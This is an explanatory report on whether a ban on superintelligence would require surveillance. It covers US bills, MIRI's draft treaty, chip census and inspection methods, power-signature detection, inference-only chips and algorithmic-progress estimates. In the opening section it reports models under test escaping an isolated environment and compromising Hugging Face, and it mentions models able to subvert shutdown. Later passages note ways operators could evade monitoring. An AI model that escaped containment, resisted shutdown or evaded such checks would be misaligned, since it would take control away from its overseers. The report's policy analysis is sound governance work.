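# Would a ban on superintelligence require global surveillance or drive development underground?

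## What would a ban forbid, and what do critics say enforcing it would do?

Superintelligence is AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say their goal is to build it, and since 2025 researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed making it illegal to develop. In this debate, a ban means a national law or treaty that prohibits developing superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Many of the people proposing a ban also want a pause, a temporary halt to training more capable AI systems.

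Supporters of a ban fear that humans could not control a superintelligent system, and they point to recent incidents. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed in late July 2026 that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some opponents doubt that the danger is real. Other objections concern what an authority would have to do to enforce a ban and what developers and states would do to get round it.

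### Compute and training runs

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training creates or changes a model by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring the errors and slightly adjusting the parameters. A training run is one such process from start to finish, and it can last for months. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training and inference both use compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

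Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of word fragments in the training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion word fragments takes about 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common reference for such estimates, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, and a real run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10^25 operations would take one H100 almost 800 years, or ten thousand H100s about a month.

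Those ten thousand chips must exchange results continually, so developers pack them close together, connect them with very fast links and supply the site with more than ten megawatts of power. Frontier development, which is work on AI systems at least as capable as the best existing ones, requires even larger installations. During training, developers also run models on a large scale to generate the attempts the models learn from.

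A ban is easier to enforce on computing hardware than on the models themselves. An inspector cannot tell how capable a model is from outside a building, and anyone who has the finished model's file can copy it. A hall full of chips with its own electricity supply is much harder to hide. Legislators who want to restrict a capability therefore tend to write rules about compute as well.

### Three forms of ban

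The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published in October 2025. Its signatories, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted that wording in a draft bill of March 2026 to stop the construction of new AI data centres. The Statement includes these two conditions for lifting the prohibition but does not specify an enforcing authority, a compute threshold, penalties, or a procedure for deciding when scientists have reached a consensus. It is compatible with light or very heavy enforcement, so a critic who objects to the enforcement has to supply the details first.

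Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By the day of introduction, the sponsors' release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New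 Federal Agency*, defined it as an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The earlier definition would have banned systems that only matched human performance, and inspectors would have had to judge both a model's current capabilities and whether someone could easily modify it to reach that level.

Both versions also count a system as superintelligence if it is capable of disempowering humanity. The release adds destroying humanity, and the sponsors give overthrowing the federal government as an example. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report, describes this as the capability "to plan and execute" such an outcome. The American ban therefore covers more than the word usually means. It could apply to a system that is somewhat better than people in most fields, or to one that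 is dangerous enough without being better in most fields.

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would forbid developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. The Standard reports that the House bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. Casar told journalists that one target is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

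The pause, which is separate from the permanent ban, would apply to AI systems whose training took at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that figure every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a particular use), and nobody could deploy one that was still unreleased. The pause would have no fixed end date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The threshold is therefore below the compute used to train a model that is more than three years old, and very far below superintelligence. Critics who say 10^25 is too low have an argument against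 the pause, but not against the permanent ban, which depends on what a system can do regardless of how much compute went into it.

After the pause, developers would need federal permission to build or distribute the most advanced models. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, inspect them before release, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. It could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet or disable it. Tom's Guide reports that company decision-makers and independent individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years if they broke the law recklessly. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company and cancels its charter. Sanders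 and Casar compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Two features of this scheme are relevant to the surveillance question. Monitoring "at all stages of the lifecycle" means access to a model while its developers are still making it, before any outsider has seen it. The provision for unaffiliated individuals extends criminal liability beyond the few companies that own large data centres, although it does not alone give the department a way to find such people.

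An American statute cannot bind a laboratory in another country. The sponsors would therefore make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls, so that nobody develops superintelligence anywhere. The present administration opposes this. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He uses the word loosely. Common Dreams reports that he has ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents.

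Neither bill has become law. The House sent its version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate sent the other to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Both bills were still in committee after the November 2026 midterm elections. Democrats won both chambers in those elections, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. If the bills don't pass before the old Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Landes also notes that once the prohibition was law, only another act of Congress could undo it. The Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, includes conditions for lifting the ban.

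A bill on superintelligence also appeared in the United Kingdom in September 2026.

The remaining form of ban is a treaty. Each member state would prohibit the work on its own territory and accept some way of checking that the others had done the same, which negotiators call verification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a ban, has published a draft treaty. If their governments sign, a treaty can cover laboratories that an American law cannot, but those governments would have to let rivals or an international body inspect some of their most sensitive facilities.

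### The objections, and the dilemma behind them

Critics have raised at least these six objections to enforcement. Some critics were writing about a pause or about global control of AI in general, but their reasoning also applies to a ban.

- Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in 2023 that schemes for worldwide control of AI lead towards worldwide surveillance.
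- Superintelligence is an evolving form of knowledge, which the United States can no more outlaw than mathematics, according to the critic's article behind Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that enforcement would concentrate power dangerously.
- Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argue that without verification each state would carry on for fear of the other's secret work.
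- Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a halt would move the work to less cautious places.
- Belrose also expects a halt to create a compute overhang, which is unused capacity to train larger models, and so a sudden jump in capability once it ends.

Most of these objections arise because a lightly enforced ban would drive development underground. Suppose companies report their large training runs, inspectors visit registered data centres, and courts punish anyone who openly breaks the law. Law-abiding developers would stop, but those willing to hide would carry on, as would a foreign state that never accepted the ban. The work would then be in the hands of people who have already shown that they will ignore a safety law.

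If the government instead tries to find hidden projects, it has to look beyond declared sites, at chip sales, electricity use, rented cloud computing, and perhaps what researchers publish and who employs them. Nearly all of the activity it sees will be lawful, so searching more thoroughly means watching more ordinary people and businesses. Enforcement strong enough to stop underground work therefore begins to look like general surveillance.

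Advocates of a ban have replies to each objection, but a reply to one can make another worse. Promising to monitor only the largest data centres would ease the worry about surveillance, but would leave room for projects that spread their training over many small sites. Tracking small clusters of chips too would close that gap but revive the worry about surveillance. Intrusive inspections and the threat of sanctions could address the fear of secret state programmes, but would create a body with more power to abuse. Limiting chip manufacture could prevent an overhang, but the authority would have to closely regulate an industry that mostly serves other purposes. The American bill has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its mandate to seek international agreements addresses the complaint that the United States would be restraining only itself, but any effective agreement would need verification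 in other countries.

Whether a ban would force a choice between broad surveillance and undetected projects depends on two quantities. Let C be the compute a project would need to reach superintelligence, and T the compute used by the smallest project an authority could reliably detect with monitoring the public would tolerate. As long as C is well above T, inspectors can leave small users alone and still catch any project capable of reaching superintelligence. If better training methods push C below T, the authority must either miss some projects or watch more people. Nobody knows the value of C, because nobody has built superintelligence. T depends on politics as well as engineering, and it is higher for a state that can hide a data centre inside a military base than for a start-up that has to rent one. People who expect C to stay high for decades can reasonably think a modest inspectorate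 would be enough, while those who expect it to fall quickly will think the same inspectorate would either be useless or grow much larger.

### Three claims that critics run together

"A ban would not work" can mean that nobody could enforce it, that enforcing it would restrict liberty or concentrate power too much, or that it would make the world less safe. Critics often move from one of these claims to another within a paragraph, though different evidence counts against each.

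The claim that nobody could enforce a ban is about whether governments could detect violators and force them to stop. The relevant evidence includes facts about chips, power supplies and intelligence services, as well as the record of earlier treaties. Judging the claim also requires a standard for how much evasion would make a ban a failure. No law catches every offender, so some evasion would not show that a ban had failed unless a single evader could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. That may be the case with superintelligence, which makes the comparison with ordinary crime less reassuring to advocates. But an evader who has to work slowly, with few chips and few colleagues, may never build it.

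Some critics accept that a ban could be enforced but argue that it shouldn't be, because of the monitoring or concentration of power that enforcement would require. Their argument depends partly on a factual question, how intrusive the monitoring would have to be, and partly on a judgement about how much intrusion the danger justifies. Two people who agree on every detail of an inspection regime can still disagree about whether it is justified, if one thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone and the other thinks that very unlikely. Critics who make this argument can't also claim that no amount of surveillance would work. They can consistently argue that mild enforcement would fail and that harsh enforcement would succeed but require too much surveillance or concentrated power.

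The article that Inside Telecom summarises calls a ban both unenforceable and "unilateral disarmament". If the ban were unenforceable everywhere, American companies would go on as before and nobody would have disarmed. The two charges are consistent only if the law would restrain American companies but not foreign ones. That worry is plausible for a national statute, but much weaker for a treaty that China had signed and that inspectors could verify.

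The claim that a ban would leave the world less safe depends on what would happen without one. A ban that some developers evaded could still be an improvement if it delayed the most dangerous work by some years. Even full compliance could do harm if the ban ended in a sudden jump in AI capabilities that left no time to adapt. The article in Inside Telecom recommends incident reporting, audits of high-risk systems and legal accountability instead of a ban. Effective auditors would also need access to companies' models and records, so a ban would add less intrusion to that system than it would to a world with no regulation.

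## How much monitoring of AI chips would a ban need?

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is detailed enough to test, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence contains no numbers and the American bill leaves most of its rules to a department that Congress has not created. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and bring almost all AI chips into buildings that inspectors can enter. The coalition would press every other state to join because, as Scher said in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. The team describes its figures as best guesses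 that would need more study.

### The treaty's rules

The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the size at which the American pause would begin. For runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, developers would need permission and would train under observation. They would not have to report smaller runs. A stricter ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty, because many of those models' files are already public and no government can recall them.

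The main ceiling is deliberately low. It would prohibit even a repeat of the training run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. They set the ceiling below the level at which they expect danger because better methods keep raising what a given amount of compute can produce.

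Permission for a run in the middle band would be hard to get by the standards of today's industry. The developer would have to submit all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list. During the run, the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the half-trained model and order a halt if the model's behaviour looked worrying.

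The treaty also regulates chips, because developers could otherwise evade these limits by training in private. Its rules cover any cluster with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. For other chips, the treaty uses H100-equivalents, based on how many operations a chip can perform per second. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by very fast links, or work together on one job. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold, as would every supercomputer.

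Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member state would have to find all such clusters on its territory and move them into declared facilities. It would also give the technical body a register of their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips after that would need to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

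### What sixteen chips can do

Suppose each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. An H100 running at half its theoretical speed can do roughly that at 8-bit precision. In a real run at 16-bit precision, it reaches only about 4 × 10^14, so the times below would be two and a half times longer.

Sixteen chips then perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They need 625,000 seconds, a little over a week, to reach 10^22 FLOP, and about 62 million seconds, or two years, to reach 10^24. The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster would therefore have to run every chip on a single model for a week to break the reporting rule, even by accident, and for two years to break the prohibition.

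| Size of training run | Rule in the draft treaty | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Less than a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | One week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Prohibited | About 1,000 years |

The compute in the last row is about 25 times the estimate for GPT-4. To finish a run of that size in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need 6.4 × 10^19 operations a second, which would take about 64,000 chips. An H100 uses around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the whole site would need about 90 megawatts, as much as 75,000 average American homes. At the treaty's prices, the chips alone would cost $2 billion. On the less favourable assumption about chip speed, the developer would need 160,000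 chips and 225 megawatts.

Recent runs are probably even larger. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. That comes to over 10^27 FLOP even at the H100 speed assumed here, and OpenAI's newest chips are faster.

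The cluster limit is thus about 4,000 times smaller than the installation needed for the 90-day run. That margin makes monitoring much harder. A site with 64,000 chips can be spotted by its power lines and cooling plant, but a cluster of 17 chips uses about 24 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few home chargers for electric cars. Satellites would not find it, so the authorities would have to learn about it from sales records, the owner or an informant.

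A treaty aimed only at frontier runs could set a much higher chip limit. If the limit were 1,600 chips, an owner could reach 10^24 FLOP in a week but would need about ten years for the 5 × 10^26 run. Such a cluster costs around $50 million and uses more than two megawatts, so inspectors could ignore nearly every university department and small company. MIRI's team wants the lower limit, which causes most of the intrusion into smaller organisations, because it thinks dangerous models may need much less compute than today's largest runs, especially if methods improve.

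### Who would be watched

The heaviest duties would fall on companies that make AI chips, cloud companies that rent them out and owners of large data centres. They would have to keep inventories, admit inspectors and ask permission to move equipment. Inspectors would need to reach any cluster within about 12 hours of landing at an international airport. The technical body could order a country to gather its chips into fewer sites if there were too many to watch.

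A university department with three H100 servers would have to move them into a declared facility and use them remotely. Many of its experiments would stay below 10^22 FLOP, but training a one-billion-parameter model on more than about 1.7 trillion word fragments would exceed that. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, on about 15 trillion. By the usual formula, that took 7 × 10^23 FLOP, near the top of the range in which American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run.

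A small firm that rents its chips would have no inspectors in its office, but its cloud provider would have to know whether it was training a model and how large the run was. If the run passed 10^22 FLOP, the firm would have to hand over its code and data, which could include medical records, trade secrets or bank details. Scher and colleagues propose logging and supervising inspectors' access to the data and forbidding them to take storage devices away. The technical body could also exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considered safe, or presume approval for them. A hospital without such an exemption would still have to either open patients' records to foreign inspectors or train a smaller model.

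The treaty could cover organisations that have nothing to do with AI development. Its definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors and may extend to other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so 40 of them have as much memory as 16 H100s. A visual-effects studio or a large gaming arena with more than 40 could exceed the limit. The treaty leaves the exact definition to an annex, so negotiators could exempt such places, though evaders might then pose as any kind of organisation that is exempt.

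Someone with an ordinary gaming computer would have no duties. If Anyone Builds It, the campaign website for a book by two of MIRI's leaders, emphasizes this point. Its *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that states could monitor all relevant facilities "with minimal impact on consumer hardware". The arithmetic supports this claim for current training methods, although methods that needed less compute would weaken it. Under the draft treaty, governments would still make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales below the limit, so that they noticed anyone assembling a cluster. A shop that sold 50 high-end cards to one customer might have to report the sale.

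People who only use a chatbot would also mostly go unmonitored, because inspectors can distinguish training from inference without reading anyone's prompts. That would change if governments ran classifiers over all prompts and answers to find forbidden research, a measure described in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). This measure would enforce limits on research, and the chip rules can work without it.

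### Finding the chips that already exist

Intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are, so the harder tasks would be finding smaller sites and checking that other countries' registers are complete. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption data, whistleblower tips, short-notice inspections and open sources such as planning documents. The treaty would also let states use "national technical means", an arms-control term that here covers satellites, thermal imaging, intercepted communications and cyber operations.

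Much of this concerns business records that governments hold or can already demand. Fithian told Nautilus that chips are expensive capital goods, and that a company that buys $10 million worth of them will tell the tax authorities because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. This argument is weaker for universities and government agencies, which generally pay no income tax and so have no deduction to lose. Governments could still use the seller's records, provided the seller was honest about the customer.

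Recent smuggling cases give some idea of how well records work. American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on using mobile networks to stop chip trafficking, the controls regulate sales but don't check where chips end up. In August 2025 federal prosecutors charged two people in California with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers were diverted along similar routes, with false paperwork about the final customer. Chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At the treaty's prices, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 H100s, half the number needed for the 90-day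 run.

Investigators reconstructed these routes from shipping and payment records, but this took months or years, and a developer can finish a training run in 90 days. The cases are evidence against any plan that relies on paperwork alone, but weaker evidence against a treaty with physical inspections, because the export controls had no worldwide register of chips and no inspectors where the chips arrived.

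A voluntary count of chips would not be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some. Counting only new chips would also fall short, since the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and even a small share of the world's stock could be a lot of computing power.

In an article for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites an estimate that US production in 2026 will equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. One B300 does the work of roughly two and a half H100s at 16-bit precision, so that is about 17 million H100s. The 64,000 chips for the 90-day run are less than 0.4 per cent of that total. A search that found 99 per cent of a single year's output would miss enough chips for two such runs.

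A search with a one per cent error could still work if inspectors also monitored electricity and cooling. Missing chips are dangerous only once somebody collects, powers and connects them, and at that point they produce 90 megawatts of heat. The census would have to be much more complete if a developer could train on thousands of small clusters over ordinary internet links. The treaty would treat those as one cluster, but an inspector would first need to discover that they were working together.

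How far monitoring reaches into private life therefore depends mainly on the size of project the agencies are looking for. To find a project with 64,000 chips, they would study power stations, customs declarations and the accounts of large companies. To find one with 17 chips, they would need to know about half-million-dollar purchases by laboratories, studios and small firms, and would depend more on informants. Intercepting messages and hacking computers could expose the private communications of people who run data centres, including those who had obeyed the rules.

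Scher and colleagues defend these powers by saying that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, some of it on Americans, and already inspects nuclear facilities. This comparison suggests governments could do the work, but it will not reassure people who think existing surveillance has gone too far. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. The US government might have to use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes, and compensate the owners of any chips it moved.

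### Tracking new chips

Keeping track of new chips is easier because few companies can make them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys enforcement methods for AI agreements, counts only three suppliers of this memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record each chip before it shipped, and the coalition could stop production at any factory where it could not do this.

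A secret factory for frontier chips is unrealistic today. One of ASML's machines travels in containers spread across 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the factory would also need mirrors, chemicals and spare parts from a few specialised suppliers. *The Closing Window* (2026) rates tracking new chips as considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. A new manufacturing method that did not need such large factories would remove that advantage, but the paper treats such a method as speculative.

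Inspectors would have to work in China as well. Feith cites estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. This is only one or two per cent of American output, but it is enough for two to six runs of the size calculated above.

Monitoring would be intensive but would focus on chip plants and their customers. Inspectors would work at perhaps a few dozen plants, and an international register would list the customers. Nobody would have to search homes or small offices for chips that inspectors had tracked from the factory. Delay makes monitoring harder, because each year of unrecorded production adds to the number of chips that agencies must later find.

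### What inspectors can check today

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things that governments could verify now or soon, including how much compute a company has, roughly or exactly where that compute is, and how the company divides it between training and inference.

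One promising method is to measure the electricity that chips use. The chips in a large training run usually work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions, known as inference, produces a less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter outside the chips could pick up the rhythm of training hidden inside a declared inference workload. The detector worked despite many attempts at concealment and weakened only when the amount of real work in each step was varied. Over a long run, it exposed most of the disguised training within a day.

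This result helps answer the surveillance objection, because a meter on the power supply cannot reveal prompts, code or trade secrets, and detection within a day is quick enough to interrupt a 90-day run. However, the method detects training in which all the chips work in step, and an operator who knows this could evade it at some loss of efficiency. It also needs a meter at the site, so it cannot find a hidden data centre.

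Other checks, such as tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips that report or restrict what they do, are much further from use. Under the treaty, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers had developed these mechanisms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the research would take 1.5 to 4 years and widespread adoption about another four. A treaty with a 120-day deadline would therefore depend on on-site inspectors for most of its first decade.

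The same survey found no practical proof-of-training for frontier runs. Proof-of-training is a record that would let an inspector confirm that a developer used only the declared data and methods to produce a model, without repeating the whole run. The survey also found almost no work on mechanisms to govern inference, even though developers increasingly improve results by giving models more compute after training. An inspector today can probably detect a large run, but checking that a permitted run follows every rule still means examining its code and data by hand.

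Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are undecided about whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want the US government to prepare for it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, calls for faster US work on verification so that governments that distrust each other could make agreements. Fithian thinks a pause is feasible but told Nautilus that the tools are still in development and may take some time to become solid.

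Better technology for remote checks could spare companies many visits from inspectors, but a government would still need a register of the chips and their owners. If inspectors did not know where a chip was, its owner could decline to install the software that reported on it.

### A pause built into the chips

MIRI's treaty lets existing chips keep running and tracks new ones instead of stopping their manufacture. Another plan, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses much the same methods. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040, while inspectors counted chips and restricted training to audited clusters. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out, the world's compute would keep growing during such a pause even if everyone complied. Inspectors would have more chips to watch each year, and the same percentage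 of missing chips would give a cheater more compute.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that he would end production of AI chips and close the factories that make them. In his testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he called this more robust than a complicated system of technical verification. But ending production would deprive people of new chips for the many uses of AI that a superintelligence ban isn't meant to stop.

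In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a compromise in a working paper. Under their "hardwired" pause, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Three members of the group, the economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, describe the plan in a Mint op-ed, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They think the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The hardware idea is older and appears in a list of possible halt measures on the website of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, alongside tracking consumer compute sales.

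The proposal relies on a difference between inference and training. Inference only passes the input forwards through the model's parameters, whereas training also requires the chip to work backwards from each error to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. Designers can restrict the operations needed for the backward step. They can also fix the parameters permanently in the circuits, so that the chip can run only one approved model.

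If inference-only chips worked as intended, no one would need to monitor what most chips were doing. A cloud company with a million of them would not need power meters or resident inspectors, because it could not use the chips efficiently for the banned work, and no one would have to examine a small firm's rented computing. Inspectors would instead check at the factories that new chips matched a permitted design.

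Users would lose some freedom in exchange. A university could run approved models without supervision but could no longer buy chips to train its own large models. The group suggests internationally governed research preserves, where scientists could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent projects. Work there would be closely observed, but this would affect far fewer people than the treaty's rules, which cover every cluster of more than 16 chips.

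The plan would still require a search for existing chips. The op-ed in Mint concedes that a pause might fail without a sufficiently comprehensive census. Until enough inference-only chips had been made to replace the existing ones, inspectors would have to check that the old chips were not training new models. Monitoring would therefore be most intrusive in the first years, when verification tools were least developed. Governments would also have to stop the owners of the approved models from exploiting a protected monopoly.

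Chips of the strictest kind already exist on a small scale. The HC1, from a Toronto start-up called Taalas, has Llama 3.1 8B permanently built into it. Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 word fragments a second for each user and draws about 200 watts, but no outsider had confirmed these figures when AI Central's *Hardwired* appeared. One large chip holds eight billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 of them at the same density. Offering a different model would require manufacturing new chips. Holliday and his co-authors argue that a pause would make such chips more attractive, since approved models would no longer be out of date within months.

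The hardwired HC1 chip also has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change how a finished model behaves. Someone could train an adapter on a few ordinary chips and load it onto thousands of HC1s. Adapters could repair flaws found after manufacture, but people could also use them to alter an approved model in ways that no regulator had tested. Removing the rewritable memory would prevent this, but operators could then fix a dangerous fault only by replacing the hardware.

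A developer with a modest number of hidden training chips might also use a much larger stock of inference-only chips that accept different models to generate the attempts that a model learns from. Restricting the inference-only chips to approved models would prevent this if the restriction held, because the half-trained model would not be approved. Some methods can also adjust a model using forward passes alone, but they are far less efficient for training a large model from scratch, so they threaten the plan only if they improve.

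Companies now divide inference into two stages, processing the prompt and generating the answer, and run each on different hardware. Nvidia pairs its general-purpose processors with specialised Groq chips, and AMD has a similar arrangement with Cerebras, as AI Central's *Tools For The Job* explains. In both systems, processors that can also train models handle the prompt, because that stage requires a lot of parallel calculation. An inference-only industry would need a chip that was fast at processing prompts but still poor at training, which is harder to design than a chip that only generates answers.

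Even if inference-only chips worked perfectly, AI could still become more capable. Operators could run an approved model for longer on each problem, connect many copies of it, or give it better software tools. If an approved model proved dangerous when used in these ways, governments would need to control inference too, and inspectors would again have to monitor what the chips were doing.

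## Would monitoring have to spread to ordinary computers?

Monitoring can leave most people alone only as long as a dangerous system needs far more compute than small firms and households own. Critics of a long ban expect better training methods to close that gap, so an authority trying to catch every dangerous project would have to keep lowering the compute threshold for monitoring. Monitoring would then reach universities and small companies, and eventually people with a good computer at home.

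Matthew Barnett made this case in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He starts from the human brain, which runs on about 12 watts. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has estimated that the brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a 32-year-old has lived about a billion seconds. Multiplying the two gives 10^24 FLOP as a guess at the compute needed to train a human-level AI. That much compute cost about $1 million in 2023, and Barnett sees little reason for the price to stop falling. He concludes that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. To show what that might involve, he quotes Nick Bostrom's description of an imagined society in which everyone must wear a collar of cameras and microphones.

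The brain figure is weak evidence about dates, because it leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before any learning began and because nobody knows how to build a machine that learns as efficiently. But even without it, the objection holds if the computing power required keeps falling until ordinary people's computers can supply it.

Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's treaty team, write that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They add that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. The dispute is about how fast the computing power needed to build dangerous AI is falling, and whether a ban would slow that decline.

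### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The figure that both sides quote most often comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his co-authors fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two similar estimates: a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold estimate from a study of prices.

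A later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), gives a higher central estimate, with a very wide range. It combined 38 tests to put 179 models on one scale of capability. It assumed that capability equals k × log(F) + b, where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

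The estimate of k is the weak point. It requires families of models that differ in size but share the same methods and data, and enough information was available on only three, all generations of Meta's Llama. Llama 2 implies a fourfold yearly fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. With statistical error included, the range for k runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The highest of the prominent estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the treaty. It measures "catch-up progress", meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by test score and tracked the smallest amount of compute that had so far been enough to reach each score. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights for the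 different scores gave about 60-fold. Overall, he expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

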